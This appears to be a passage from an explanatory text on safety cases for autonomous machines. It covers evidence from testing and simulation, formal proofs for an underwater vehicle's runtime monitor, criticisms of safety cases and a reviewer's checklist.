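These bounds understate the risk while people are present if the aisles are often empty. If people are present a tenth of the time, a million operating hours contain 100,000 hours of exposure, and the bound is 30 injuries per million hours of exposure. One injury during the million operating hours would raise the bound from 3 to 4.7 injuries per million operating hours.

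The same rule applies to staged tests, where 300 approaches without a failure support a failure rate no better than one in a hundred.

### Where the rest of the evidence comes from

Component tests can show much more in much less time because they measure a margin, while an uneventful shift shows only that nobody was hurt. For example, a machine that stops in 0.92 m against a limit of 0.99 m has a margin of 7 cm, and monthly tests show whether that margin is shrinking. Makers of scanners and controllers can also estimate failure rates from data on far more units than one warehouse owns.

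Simulation covers combinations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. The team could simulate 100,000 encounters, with people entering from every gap at different speeds. But if the program assumes that the scanner always detects a person, the team can't learn anything about detection from a lack of collisions. The team also can't apply the 3/n rule to simulated hours and present the result as the real injury rate, because the result applies only to the simulation.

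A team validates a simulation by comparing its predictions with real tests that the team did not use to build the model. The team should write down the predictions before testing, and the tests should include the encounters in which the simulated vehicle stops closest to someone. If the real vehicle stops up to 8 cm beyond the predicted point, the team should subtract at least 8 cm from every simulated gap. The comparison holds only for the conditions tested, so dry-floor tests do not validate a wet-floor simulation. The team should also check how the simulated people move, since a real picker may turn round halfway across an aisle.

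Hawkins and colleagues describe a useful intermediate step, in which real components supply inputs to the simulation. Connecting the vehicle's real scanner would test the simulation with realistic measurements, but the model of the brakes would still need separate checks.

Mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling because it covers every case in a model. The model still has to match the machine, as with the monitor proofs described earlier. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise using proof cautiously and alongside testing.

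### Two safety cases for underwater vehicles

In *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM*, Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020) built part of a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle weighing less than 200 kg, intended for maintenance in an enclosed pond. Their case concerned the vehicle's runtime monitor. In one mode, the monitor passes on the operator's commands. In two others, it advises a speed of 1 m/s, or 0.1 m/s near obstacles. In a fourth, it is meant to steer the vehicle away from a collision.

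The team wrote the requirements, a model of the monitor and the argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs). Isabelle reports an error if the argument cites an unproved theorem. With the team's additions, it also rejects calculations that mix up units, such as adding metres to metres per second.

| | What the case contained |
|---|---|
| Argued | Named parts of the model implement three of the requirements, including when the vehicle may leave operator control |
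| Proved | The monitor never gets stuck in a state where it can do nothing; its searches for the nearest obstacles keep its data within the stated rules |
| Assumed | The sensors supply adequate information; only the nearest fixed and nearest moving obstacles matter |
| Unfinished | The collision-avoidance manoeuvre, the timing, the vehicle's physical motion and the rest of the argument |

The proofs did not establish that the vehicle avoids collisions, because the avoidance manoeuvre was still under development. Isabelle also did not check that the wording of each requirement matched the model. One requirement lets the vehicle leave operator control only below 0.1 m/s, while the model also allows exactly 0.1 m/s. That difference is harmless, but a larger one could also go undetected.

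A more serious problem is that the model defines an obstacle as static if it has no horizontal speed, so a diver rising straight up would count as static. The vehicle could then enter its main operating mode with the diver just over 0.3 m away, instead of the 7.5 m required for a moving obstacle. This may not matter in a pond without divers, but it would invalidate the safety case if the owner moved the vehicle to open water.

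*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes the other case, in which SACE was applied to a demonstrator for the defence sector. King and Nair combined it with model-based safety assurance, which builds the safety work on the engineers' digital model of the vehicle. They struggled to find evidence that anyone had used either approach on a real project, particularly in defence, so they had to plan much of the application themselves. SACE's guidance still lists fuller case studies as future work. Teams that adopt the method should allow time to plan how to apply it, and reviewers will have few finished safety cases to use for comparison.

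Certification can supply some of the missing structure. According to RINA's *Herne XLAUV charts new certification course*, BAE Systems' Herne is on course to be the first extra-large AUV certified under Lloyd's Register's code for unmanned marine systems. The company says it has planned for certification from the start, which is cheaper than discovering late that a vehicle lacks a necessary backup. But the certificate would not by itself show that Herne was safe near divers, which would need a separate claim supported by evidence that the vehicle detects them.

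### Criticisms of safety cases

People who write a safety case usually know the conclusion before they start. Their employer wants to deploy the machine, so they look for evidence that it is safe and may explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that work on the safety case had suffered because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years.

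Richard Hawkins, SACE's lead author, accepts much of this criticism. In a 2025 talk reported in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), he discussed the Nimrod report and said practice is often still poor. He wants authors to look for ways the system may be unsafe and to record challenges alongside the argument. He also thinks engineers need to use existing tools better rather than invent new ones.

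Tidy diagrams can also mislead readers, because a box labelled "evidence" looks the same whether it refers to a thorough trial or a weak one. SACE's own templates carry this risk. In the one for hazardous failures, the evidence that the team identified the failures correctly is the team's own analysis report. Defenders reply that a diagram at least makes missing evidence obvious, while a long report can hide it. Both points are fair, so reviewers should read some of the test reports before looking at the diagram.

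The most basic criticism of safety cases is that little direct evidence shows they reduce accidents. Industries often introduce them after a disaster, along with new rules and inspections, so their separate effect is hard to measure. Evidence is also lacking for claims about the machines themselves. Twomey (2025) notes in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* that the broad claim that autonomy makes shipping safer remains unverified.

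The best reply is that writing the argument down exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix. In the aisle example, the two defeaters led to extra scanners and a lower speed limit. A company can test for this benefit by counting the design changes its safety case prompted. If there were none, the company probably wrote the case after making all the decisions. A regulator can reasonably require a safety case if reviewers have the time and access to examine it and the authority to reject it, but should not treat its existence as evidence of safety.

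### A reviewer's checklist

For high-risk machines, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the people who review the design may need to come from a different organisation. The same is sensible for the safety case as a whole. The reviewer should visit the site, watch the machine stop, and work through these questions:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the main claim name the place, the people, the machine's version and an acceptable failure rate? | "The vehicle is safe for collaborative use" |
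| Who could turn up without being in the operating context? | No mention of cleaners, visitors or contractors |
| Does the evidence come from this version, load and floor? | Tests of an earlier model or an empty vehicle |
| Do the sub-claims cover every way the accident could happen? | Nobody can explain why the list is complete |
| Could one fault undermine several pieces of evidence? | Two cameras that run the same trained network |
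| Which defeaters did the authors record, and which remain unanswered? | None recorded |
| Who checks each assumption, and how often? | "The floor is dry", with nobody responsible |
| Which real tests validated the simulation, and what was the largest error? | Only an average error, or only tests used to build the model |
| What does the machine do outside its operating context? | "This will not happen" |
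| Can the authors produce the raw data behind any claim the reviewer picks? | Only summaries are available |

### When to reopen the case

A safety case describes a machine and a place at one moment. Wagner and Carlan, who work for a company that assesses autonomous vehicles, argue that an outdated case gives a false sense of safety. They propose attaching *safety performance indicators* to the case's claims. These are measurements that show when a claim may be false. *Lagging* indicators record events such as crashes and near misses. *Leading* indicators track problems such as sensor faults, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

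In the aisle, useful leading indicators would be the longest braking distance each month, the slowest response to a stop command, and the number of times a person first appears less than 4.0 m ahead. Each indicator needs a limit and someone with authority to act when it is crossed. If a vehicle takes more than 0.99 m to brake, staff should withdraw it that day. If several vehicles do so in one month, the maintenance claim is probably wrong and the whole fleet should slow down or stop.

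Some events should reopen the case even if every indicator is within its limit:

| Event | What to do in the aisle case |
|---|---|
| Software update | Find every claim that depends on the changed code; repeat the timing and zone tests unless the team can show that the update cannot affect them |
| Layout change | Check the map, sight lines and fixed scanners again; walk the new routes |
| Near miss | Find out which claim was false, or which cause the argument left out, even if nobody was hurt |
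| Broken assumption | Restrict or stop the vehicles until the team has a new argument, for example if people start to run through the aisle |

Software can help trace the effects of a change. When someone changes a distance in the model by Foster and colleagues, Isabelle automatically rechecks the proofs that depend on it. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a method for evaluating a safety case automatically while the machine is working, with an AUV as its example. But these tools can only check what someone has written into the model or measured. If pickers start standing on the bottom shelf to reach higher goods, their legs are above the scanner's beam and no indicator changes. Supervisors therefore need to keep watching how people use the aisle, and pickers need an easy way to report what they see.
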